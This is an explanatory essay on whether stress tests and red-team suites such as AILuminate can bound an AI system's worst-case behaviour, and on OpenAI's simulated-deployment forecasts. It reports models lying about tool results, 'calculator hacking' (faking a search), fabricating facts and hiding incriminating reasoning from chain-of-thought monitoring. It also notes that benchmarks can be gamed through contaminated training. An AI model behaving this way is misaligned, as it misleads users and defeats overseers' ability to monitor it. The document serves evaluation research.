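# Bounding the worst-case behaviour of AI systems through stress testing

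## What a worst-case bound claims

Stress testing an AI system means putting it in hard, rare or hostile situations to see how badly it behaves. The idea is older than AI. Engineers of real-time control systems have long run their programs under maximum load before trusting them. To stress test a language model, testers usually collect adversarial prompts, score the model's answers for harm and count the bad ones. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight.

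People who rely on stress-test results mostly want a worst-case bound (or upper bound), which is stronger than a list of failures. The bound is a stated level that the severity or probability of bad behaviour does not exceed under stated conditions. Whether test results support such a bound depends a good deal on what is being bounded.

A chat assistant may remember what its user has told it and draft messages to landlords, employers and doctors. It must not reveal private data to a recipient who has no legitimate reason to know it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at Meta for such assistants. The test has ten invented users, each with an average of 147 personal facts and about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. The same fact can be necessary in one task and inappropriate in another, so the researchers labelled facts separately for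 each task.

### The system, the failure and the grader

A bound on the assistant covers more than the language model inside it. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, Srivastava (2026) evaluates the configured system, which includes the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. If the operator gives the assistant access to a calendar, earlier test results describe a different system. Srivastava also separates failure from harm. A bound on failures is not a bound on harm, because an assistant that tells a courier an address the courier already has may break a rule without hurting anyone, and an assistant that works exactly as intended can still hurt someone.

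A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, also has to decide which outputs count as failures. In CIMemories the grader was a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which checked each draft for the facts it revealed. A second model, GPT-5, had labelled the facts beforehand while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so disputed cases were not counted.

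The word "reveal" is ambiguous. *InferPriv* (2026) examines whether assistants leave cues in ordinary messages from which a recipient could infer a sensitive attribute. A draft that declines a dinner invitation because of "the new medication" does not name the illness, so a grader that looks for the name would pass it.

Grading errors carry straight through to the number at the end. If the true failure rate is *p*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate that a tester should expect to observe as

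observed rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

where TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both fail half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates come out at 46% and 60% because the grader errs in different directions. For rare failures the distortion can be much larger. With one leak in 10,000 answers, a grader that flags 1% of harmless answers inflates the rate about a hundredfold. That error is at least on the cautious side. A grader that misses half the leaks halves the observed rate, and any bound computed from it is too low.

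### Four claims that sound alike

"The assistant will not leak private data" could mean at least four things.

**The greatest severity over all possible inputs.** Let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the severity of answer *y* to input *x*. The claim concerns

*W* = max *S*(*x*, *y*), over every input *x* and every answer *y* that the assistant could give to it.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines worst-case risk in much the same way, as the largest loss on any input that can occur, and contrasts it with expected risk, the average loss. A model with a low average loss can do arbitrarily badly on a particular input. *W* does not depend on how often the bad input occurs, so a worst-case bound is the claim to use when deciding what the assistant may store or access in the first place. If an operator could not accept even one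 disclosure of a medical record, the surest remedy is to keep medical records out of the assistant's memory. A maximum also requires less measurement than an average, because outcomes only need to be ranked from mild to grave. Srivastava warns against converting such rankings into numbers and averaging them.

**The failure rate in deployment.** The deployment distribution, *D*, is the mix of inputs that a system receives in actual use, with the frequency of each. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same input may produce a leak on one occasion and none on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a fixed input produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, here *e*(*x*). The failure rate is the average of these chances over actual use:

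*p* = average of *e*(*x*), with *x* drawn from *D*.

This is the figure to use for choosing between two versions of the assistant, or for judging whether the expected number of leaks is tolerable given how useful the assistant is. Usefulness has to be part of that judgement because, as Mireshghallah and colleagues point out, a model that reveals nothing is private but useless. GPT-4o leaked the smallest share of private facts among the eight models in CIMemories, 14.8% over five attempts at each task, but it also passed on only 44% of the facts that the tasks required.

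**The chance of at least one failure in *N* uses.** If every use is an independent draw from *D*,

*R*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The formula matters when a single failure would be a disaster and the system has many users. If a system fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.1% over a thousand uses and 63% over a million. A trial with a few hundred users can therefore show no failures even when a failure after launch is almost certain.

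Repeated use doesn't always behave like independent draws. In CIMemories, the share of private facts that GPT-5 had leaked at least once rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers sampled five answers per task. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each of five independent rounds, the last figure would have been about 40%. The lower result would be expected if some facts are much more prone to leak than others, since a fact that leaks twice counts only once. When the inputs are already fixed, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *e*(*x*₁))(1 − *e*(*x*₂))…(1 − *e*(*x*ₙ)), which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk. Training also affects how steeply leaks accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model reached about 26% on the same benchmark after 48 tasks, but stayed under 5% after training with a new method.

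**The success rate of an attacker with a stated budget.** Here somebody picks the inputs on purpose:

*A*(*B*) = max, over attack strategies that cost at most *B*, of the chance that the strategy produces a failure.

The budget in a worst-case bound may be a number of attempts, hours of work or a level of access. An operator needs the bound when opening the assistant to strangers, or when deciding how many attempts to allow before an account locks. The bound means very little without the budget. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They also examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 sampled answers for each harmful request and the second had one, so the two percentages measured different things.

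One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. Suppose that one conversation in a million contains a certain odd phrase, that the phrase always makes the assistant print its memory, and that nothing else does. The failure rate is then one in a million, and a thousand ordinary conversations will almost certainly pass without a failure. But an attacker who knows the phrase will succeed on the first attempt, and *W* is as bad as the contents of the memory allow.

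Some of these claims imply others. *R*(*N*) cannot exceed *N* times *p*, so a bound on the failure rate gives a bound for any number of uses, though a weak one when *N* is large. If no input can produce a leak of a given severity, the rate of such leaks is zero and no attacker can obtain one. But a low failure rate does not protect against someone who chooses the inputs.

### Found failures and passed tests

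If a tester gets the assistant to disclose a diagnosis to a landlord, then *W* is at least as bad as that disclosure, whatever the other tests showed. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues point out that any attack on an image classifier, however crude, gives a lower bound on the true risk.

Passing a test suite does not prove that a worst-case bound holds, because the suite may not have included the worst input. Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of computer science, remarked that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, notes that this does not apply when the number of possible inputs is finite and one can try them all. A chat assistant has too many possible inputs for that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just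 twenty tokens.

Searching deliberately for bad inputs makes finding one more likely, but it doesn't prove that no worse input exists. A search that misses the worst input understates the risk and may create what *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) calls "a false sense of security". Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have the same problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), citing Barnett and Thiergart (2024), describes it as widely accepted in the field that tests can establish only a lower bound on an AI system's capability.

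Passing a test suite does not limit even the failure rate when the test inputs differ from those in use. Kaur gives a short proof, which also applies to the assistant. Suppose the assistant leaks in every Portuguese conversation and in no English one. It will pass an English test suite of any length. That result limits the failure rate on English prompts, but if the operator then launches in Brazil, the failure rate there will be close to 100%.

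Very hard tests may not make up for this, because an AI system that passes them may still fail in easier conditions. Engineers who test control systems under maximum load assume that a system which handles the worst case will handle the rest, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues from experimental results that this assumption does not hold for AI agents. The CIMemories figures lend some support to this concern, since those leaks occurred during everyday errands with no attacker present. An assistant could withstand an elaborate interrogation and still disclose too much personal information in a letter to a landlord.

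*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models that behave differently under a hidden condition. It proves that even an evaluator who chooses each query based on earlier answers will, in the worst case, misjudge the risk by at least a certain amount if the queries are too few relative to how rare the condition is.

This lopsidedness applies to evidence about the maximum, but evidence about a rate behaves differently. Kaur tests a model on 520 prompts to compare two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%. A run with no failures shifts the odds about 14-fold towards the lower rate. A run with exactly one failure also shifts them towards the lower rate, by about 7-fold, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce around five failures. If the two rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a run with no failures barely moves the odds, while one failure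 nearly doubles them in favour of the higher rate. A single failure therefore proves that failures are possible, but it may still be evidence that they are less common.

To get from passed tests to an upper bound, a tester has to add a premise, and there are four main candidates:

1. Random sampling: if the test inputs are a random sample from the deployment distribution, or from one with a known limit on the density ratio (how many times more common an input is in deployment than in the test), then the number of passes limits the failure rate at a chosen level of confidence.
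2. The shape of the tail: if the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of inputs along a known curve, testers can extend the curve beyond what they observed, as Jones and colleagues do from at most 1,000 test queries to as many as 90,000.
3. A strong search: if a search would find a failure wherever one exists, and it finds none in a relaxation (a test setting that allows everything the deployment allows, and more), then the deployment has none either.
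4. Proof over all cases: formal verification, which reasons about a mathematical model of the system, can establish that failures are absent, although *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, a survey of testing methods, notes that it often has difficulty with large problems.

### Sound and tight

A bound is sound if the true value never lies beyond it, or does so only with a stated small probability. It is tight if it lies close to the true value. "The failure rate is at most 100%" is sound, but it is true even of an assistant that leaks in every conversation, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to deploy this one.

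Suppose the assistant holds a million conversations a day and its true failure rate, which nobody knows, is 1 in 100,000. It would then leak about ten times a day.

| Stated bound on the failure rate | Leaks a day if the rate equalled the bound | Does the true rate lie within it? | Bound divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | yes | 100,000 |
| 0.57% | 5,700 | yes | 570 |
| 0.002% | 20 | yes | 2 |
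| 0.0001% | 1 | no | 0.1 |

By Kaur's calculation, a clean run of 520 prompts supports the second row at 95% confidence, provided that the prompts are independent random draws from the deployment distribution. That bound still allows up to 5,700 leaks a day. An operator who can handle 50 complaints a day can go ahead based on the third row, but the first two rows don't help with that decision. Only the last row is false, although it looks the most reassuring.

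Outside an invented example, the true rate is unknown, so confidence that a bound is sound has to come from the premise behind it. Checking that premise takes most of the effort. Tightness is easier to check, because the failures testers have already found give a lower limit on the true rate. Suppose a bound puts an attacker's chance of success at 30% at most. If the best known attack within the same budget reliably succeeds 25% of the time, the bound, if sound, is at most 1.2 times the true rate. If the best known attack succeeds once in a million attempts, the bound may be very loose, or the attackers may not have tried hard enough.

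## When a generic test suite can bound a deployed system

An operator who needs to bound an assistant's worst-case behaviour will often find published test results for the underlying model. These usually come from a generic suite, which is a fixed collection of stress tests meant for many models and uses. The results are free, but they only show how the model answered the suite's prompts. To infer how the assistant will answer its own users, the operator needs an argument about how those users' prompts relate to the ones in the suite.

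### How testers build and score a suite

AILuminate is a large industry suite for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, a nonprofit that maintains shared AI benchmarks, developed it through a working group that anyone could join. MLCommons currently lists a safety suite (version 1.0) and a draft jailbreak suite (version 0.5). The jailbreak suite covers the same hazards with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), version 1.1 came out in February 2025 and added French, but MLCommons still describes the safety suite as version 1.0.

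The suite has twelve hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), are hazards only in some applications.

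*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons assembled the prompts. Three contractors supplied roughly equal numbers, spread evenly over the hazards and over two invented types of user. The naive user asks outright for something harmful, while the knowledgeable user adds a pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The 24,000 English prompts are split into two sets of 12,000, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for official grading. Each test is a single prompt and a single answer.

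A group of language models then marks each answer as violating or not. MLCommons tuned this grader to miss few violations, even though that produces many false alarms, so the score probably overstates the true violation rate.

The score is the percentage of violating answers, which MLCommons converts into a grade. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The others depend on a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and that anyone can download, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference rate. The right-hand column below shows the result for one hazard in an unfinished Chinese-language version, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*.

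| Grade | Threshold for violating answers | Range for violent crimes, Chinese demo |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% | 0–0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate | 0.1–22.8% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 22.8–68.4% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 68.4–100% |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate | out of reach |

These ranges imply a reference rate of 45.6%, so a system could give violating answers to two-thirds of the prompts about violent crime and still earn a Good for that hazard. Some of those violations may be false alarms, and the demo is a work in progress, but readers can't infer a limit on the failure rate from a relative grade unless they also know the reference rate. The reference rate should also fall over time as small models improve, so the failure rate that earns a Good may change from year to year.

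MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that the tests "only have negative predictive power", which means that a good result shows only that the testers found no critical weakness. MLCommons also explains that a good grade indicates that a system's risk is no higher than the reference system's within the tested scope, "not that it is risk free". An Excellent grade would be more informative, since it allows at most 12 violating answers in 12,000, but no system had earned one when MLCommons published its jailbreak draft.

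Academic test suites differ in how they score responses. *HarmBench* (2024) describes a suite for measuring whether models refuse harmful requests under attack, which began with 18 automated attack methods and 33 language models. Its grader is a language model that its developers trained to approximate human judgements, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced StrongREJECT, which gives a model a full score only if it provides specific information that fully answers a forbidden question. The grader records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5, according to the instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). The StrongREJECT researchers found that earlier automated graders significantly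 overstated how well jailbreaks work, because jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards also tend to make its answers worse. An operator who compares percentages from two suites may therefore be comparing results based on different definitions of failure.

### Carrying a result from the test to deployment

Suppose that the operator accepts a suite's definition of failure. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of deployment inputs that are *x*, and *T*(*x*) the share of test inputs that are *x*. With *e*(*x*) for the elicitation probability, as before, the failure rates in deployment and on the test are

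*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) *e*(*x*)  and  *q* = Σ *T*(*x*) *e*(*x*).

Both sums contain the same *e*(*x*), which assumes that the testers examined the system the operator will deploy and that it responds to a given input the same way in testing and in deployment.

Now suppose that no input is more than *c* times as common in deployment as in the test, so that *D*(*x*) ≤ *c* × *T*(*x*) for every *x*. Replacing *D*(*x*) in the first sum with the larger quantity *c* × *T*(*x*) gives

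*p* ≤ Σ *c* *T*(*x*) *e*(*x*) = *c* × *q*.

The deployment failure rate is at most *c* times the test failure rate, where the smallest valid *c* is the maximum density ratio. This ratio is at least 1 because the shares add up to 100% in both deployment and testing, so this argument never produces a deployment bound stronger than the test bound.

Some inputs may never occur in the test. For them *T*(*x*) is zero and no value of *c* is large enough. Let *u* be their total share of deployment. The test puts no limit on how often they fail, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so they add at most *u*:

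*p* ≤ *c* × *q* + *u*,

where *c* is now the largest ratio among the inputs that the test can sample.

Suppose the assistant receives three kinds of request and the test has established a bound of 1% on *q*. The last two columns add requests in Portuguese, which make up 0.5% of use and are not in the test. The other shares fall slightly so that the total stays at 100%.

| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of use | Ratio | Share of use with Portuguese | Ratio |
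|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 69.65% | 3.48 |
| Questions about stored facts | 30% | 29.9% | 1.00 | 29.75% | 0.99 |
| Attempts to extract private data | 50% | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.10% | 0.002 |
| Requests in Portuguese | 0% | – | – | 0.5% | none |

Without the Portuguese requests, *c* is 3.5 and the bound on deployment is 3.5%. With them, the bound is 3.48 × 1% + 0.5%, or 3.98%. Portuguese requests are only one in 200, but they account for an eighth of the bound because the operator has to assume that they all fail. More testing on the other requests cannot bring the bound below 0.5%.

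Adding a few Portuguese prompts to the suite would lower the bound, provided there are enough of them. If only one test prompt in 10,000 were in Portuguese, their ratio would be 50 and the formula would give a useless bound of 50%. The operator could still treat Portuguese as untested and keep the 3.98% bound. With 18 Portuguese prompts in a suite of 12,000, the ratio drops to 3.3, which is below the ratio for letters. If the test still supports a 1% bound, the bound on deployment falls to about 3.5%.

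The formula gives the worst case for a given test result, and the true failure rate may be far lower. Suppose that exactly 1% of the test prompts fail, and ignore the Portuguese requests. If all the failures are letters, 5% of letters fail, which amounts to 3.5% of use, the most the bound allows. If all the failures come from attempts to extract data, 2% of those attempts succeed, which amounts to 0.002% of use. The overall test score is the same in both cases, but the deployment failure rates differ by a factor of 1,750. If the suite reports a failure rate for each kind of request, the operator can remove this ambiguity by multiplying each rate by that kind's share of use and adding the results.

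All of this assumes that the mix within each kind is also the same in the test and in use. Suppose that health letters make up 5% of the letters in the test and 25% of the letters in use. They are then 1% of the whole test and 17.5% of all use, a ratio of 17.5, which raises the bound from 3.5% to 17.5%. An assistant that mishandles every health letter and nothing else would fail on 1% of the test and 17.5% of use, exactly meeting the bound. The table of three kinds does not show this because it groups all letters together.

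If an operator kept splitting the kinds until each contained a single prompt, the condition would fail, because users almost never type a test prompt word for word and nearly every real input would count as untested. So a transfer argument for free text always needs a judgement that inputs of the same kind are similar enough for the failure rate on the tested ones to represent the rest. This is a strong assumption, since rewording a prompt can change the answer.

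### Why the condition seldom holds

AILuminate contains only requests from malicious or vulnerable users. It omits almost everything people ask an ordinary assistant, so *u* would be close to 100% in a bound on all of deployment. The operator can make a narrower claim about single requests in English that fall under the twelve hazards and come from users no more skilled than the two kinds of user in the test. The twelve hazards and two kinds of user give 24 combinations, which are equally common in the test. Even if every hazardous request in deployment came from one combination, *c* would be only 24, and a failure rate of 0.1% on the test would limit the failure rate among such requests to 2.4%. This bound would be useful if the prompts in each combination resembled real users' requests.

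It is hard to know whether they do, because nobody sampled the prompts from actual use. MLCommons drew the official set at random from a larger pool, so a score on the set is evidence about the pool, but contractors wrote the pool to order. Fifteen volunteers checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, and MLCommons compared the lengths of its prompts with those of real chatbot users. Neither check comes close to estimating a density ratio. In an appendix on ways the benchmark could fail, Ghosh and colleagues list remedies that MLCommons has not adopted, including a public comparison with prompts from a system in use. They consider it almost impossible to record real requests of this kind because of users' privacy and the content of the requests.

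The choice of prompts has a large effect on the result. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 39 systems faced plain hazardous prompts and then prompts with jailbreak techniques applied. Thirty-five earned a lower grade under the jailbreaks, 29 by one step and six by two. The other four kept their grades, but a score can fall without changing the grade, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that safety performance fell for every model tested. Ghosh and colleagues expect expert attackers who adapt to a particular model to do substantially better still. But the CIMemories leaks suggest that a suite of hostile prompts doesn't necessarily overstate the failure rate in ordinary use.

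Languages are a common source of untested inputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) finds that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. These gaps matter little to an operator whose users all write in English, but *u* could be large for a service with users all over the world.

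Contamination, which happens when a developer trains a model on a suite's prompts, leaves the density ratio unchanged, but the score is no longer a fair estimate of *q*. Suppose a model fails on 5% of hazardous requests, and its developer trains it to refuse 12,000 published prompts. The model may then fail on 0% of those prompts and still fail on nearly 5% of new ones. The transfer formula would incorrectly give an upper bound of 0% on the deployed system's failure rate.

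A developer can train on a benchmark's prompts without intending to cheat. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that a company may record prompts during an online test and later train on them. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret and holds others in reserve. It also hides the grader, because a developer who had it could use it to screen answers and get a perfect score from a system that was not perfectly safe. The practice prompts provide a partial check, because MLCommons balanced them with the official prompts so that a system should score about the same on both. A much better score on the practice set would suggest that the developer had trained on it.

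Other test builders have reached the same conclusion about secrecy. Scale AI, a data company, withheld the 600 chemistry questions in DualChem, which it developed with a US government centre. Its head of policy said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). MLCommons (2026) plans to offer private benchmarks that developers can run before a release. But an operator who cannot read the prompts cannot compare them with what users actually ask, so *c* becomes harder to estimate.

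Even a fresh, well-matched suite supports no bound if the testers ran it on the wrong system. Developers often publish results for a bare model, and the operator then adds instructions, tools, memory and filters. In the first AILuminate results, two Mistral models each rose from Fair through the company's ordinary interface to Good with output moderation, which filters the answers. A bound on the bare model remains sound for the filtered system, though it may be loose, if the filter only ever replaces answers with refusals and the grader never counts a refusal as a failure. The bound is not guaranteed to hold if the operator adds access to a calendar or an instruction to be as helpful as possible.

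MLCommons treats a system as new if any part of it changes, even if the operator has only reworded its standing instructions or adjusted the randomness of its answers. Under its rules, developers who advertise a result must present the altered system as untested. Governments have made less progress on this question. By February 2026, a network of AI institutes that includes those of the UK, the US and the EU had agreed on several principles for testing models but was still discussing how to extend evaluation to whole systems, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

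Some harms exist only in one application, and a generic suite has neither the inputs to elicit them nor a suitable rule for grading them. The privacy category in AILuminate covers nonpublic information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address or a bank account number. Under this definition, a letter that tells a landlord about a tenant's diagnosis might not count as a violation, while a message that gives a courier the user's home address might, even though the user wants the parcel. The suite is unlikely to elicit either message because its prompts do not include a stored history of the user's life.

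A pharmacy with a chatbot would have a similar problem with specialised advice. Under the AILuminate grading rules, graders accept medical advice that carries a disclaimer and ignore whether it is accurate. A chatbot that recommended ten times the correct dose and suggested consulting a doctor could pass, so the pharmacy would need a test that checks the doses.

### What generic suites do well

Comparing two models requires much less than bounding one of them. If model A fails less often than model B on every kind of request, it also fails less often on any mix of those kinds, so the operator doesn't need to know how common each kind is in deployment. The test requests within each kind still have to be representative of those in deployment. Grader errors also matter less when they affect both models alike, which is part of the reason AILuminate grades against a reference system. But the errors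 don't always cancel, and Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally unsafe systems get different scores.

Comparing overall scores is riskier. With the three kinds of request in the table, a model that fails on 1% of the test, always on letters, will fail on 3.5% of use. One that fails on 2% of the test, always on attempts to extract data, will fail on 0.004% of use. An operator who went by the overall score would pick the wrong model. AILuminate grades each hazard separately, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

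Comparison also requires different developers to run the same tests, and for a long time they mostly did not. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models as of March 2024. In response, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 prominent models. MLCommons has since benchmarked 109 models, according to its publication *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

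Generic suites can also find known kinds of failure with little effort. Software sends the prompts and grades the answers, so a developer can repeat the test after every update. A failure found this way is informative even without a density ratio, and a sudden rise in failures after an update is a good reason to delay the release. The developer should also check for excessive refusals, since a system that refuses everything can do well on AILuminate. For this reason, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public ranking, tests legitimate requests alongside harmful ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

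Finally, some hazards hardly depend on the application. Instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous from a travel assistant as from a homework tutor. The same definition and grader can serve both, and operators have little reason to each write a thousand prompts of their own. Each operator still has to run the prompts on its own finished system, in its users' languages, before it can claim a bound. The operator of the assistant with a memory could sensibly take the weapons prompts from AILuminate and spend the rest of its testing budget on prompts about letters to landlords.

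## Testing for one application by simulating its use

An operator can avoid much of the guesswork about density ratios by building a test from the application's own traffic. The test inputs then look like what users type, but the result covers only that application, and the operator has to repeat the work whenever the application changes much.

### Building the test

The operator starts by describing the application. For the assistant with a memory, this means writing down who uses it, what standing instructions it has, which tools it can call, which data it can read and whom it could hurt. The people it could hurt include some who don't use it, such as a relative whose illness comes up in a letter to the landlord, and the operator should list them too. Each harm needs its own grading rule, so a harm that nobody thinks of at this stage will probably go unmeasured.

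The best source of test inputs is a random sample of real conversations with an earlier version. Selecting only difficult conversations would bias the sample, because their failure rate can't stand in for the rate among all conversations. An operator with a new product has no such records. It could run a small pilot or ask likely users to write requests, but both substitutes weaken any claim about the deployment distribution.

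The operator then has to rebuild the environment, including the instructions, filters, stored data and tools. Tools are the hard part, because a test that sends real letters or moves real money can do the harm it was meant to measure. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in simulation. The test agent sees the same tool descriptions as the live one, but any tool that would change something returns a made-up response in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. It doesn't test the bank's back-end systems, delays, stored state or side effects, so an agent could pass even if its repeated request would trigger a double refund.

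The operator should finalize the grader before anyone reads the results, because many answers will be borderline and a team that wants to launch can always find reasons to excuse a few more. The operator should also set the sample size and the failure rate that would block a release before then, so that the team can't adjust either one to change the outcome.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

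The largest published test of this kind comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay conversations from a deployed model with a candidate that OpenAI has not yet released. The method has five steps:

1. Sample the inputs. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
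2. Generate new answers. The candidate model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the live product. It writes only one reply, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.
3. Look for new kinds of failure. An automated audit searches the replies for misbehaviour that is not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Fix the graders and count. The researchers add any important new behaviour to the list, freeze a grading prompt for each behaviour and measure how often it occurs. That frequency is the forecast for deployment.
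5. Check the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic. They look for behaviours missing from the list and compare the predicted rates with the real ones.

They applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The list had 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence, and nine mostly covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

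Even this sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If people discuss their most sensitive matters in temporary chats, the forecast does not cover those conversations.

The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome; the others were reconstructions. They registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts in April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The results below use the April forecasts, so they are a fair blind test, but OpenAI did not have those exact numbers when it decided to release the model.

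### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their method with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

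The gap is smaller than it looks from the percentages, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category. The extremism prompts never produced a failure with any model, so they could not show whether the failure rate had risen or fallen. Without extremism, the score is nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the difficult prompts. Still, a test suite is a poor basis for a bound if it can record no failures while the real rate rises more than fivefold, as happened with extremism between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

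Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release, so the method separates common failures from rare ones well. The correlation doesn't show how close the forecasts were, because forecasts that were all a tenth of the true rate would correlate perfectly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure for this, a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

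Another comparison was less favourable. The researchers had predicted that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that each rate stays the same as with the previous model. The data did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across categories was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Six of the categories show why:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Real rate divided by forecast |
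|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is an excellent forecast, and any flaw in the simulation can only make its forecast worse. The simulation helps when a rate does change, as with lying about tools, which tripled. It forecast better than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. An operator doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it makes sense to compare the two forecasts and investigate when they disagree.

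None of these forecasts is an upper bound. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were below the real rate. Multiplying every forecast by four would have made 19 of them at least as high as the real rate, but doing the same for all 20 would have taken a factor of about 21. These factors were worked out after the real rates were known, so they might not be large enough for the next model.

The comparison also cannot reveal a bad grader, because both the forecast and the "real" rate depend on the same grader. If it misses half of all lies in both, the two rates can still match. For the misaligned behaviours, the grader relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is becoming a problem because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

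### Where the errors came from

The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. In a retrospective test, the automated audit found it in a simulated deployment of that model, so the method would have exposed it before release. Three releases were not enough to show how sensitive the audit is, because calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in that period, and it was fairly common.

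To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ replay rate) × (replay rate ÷ real rate).

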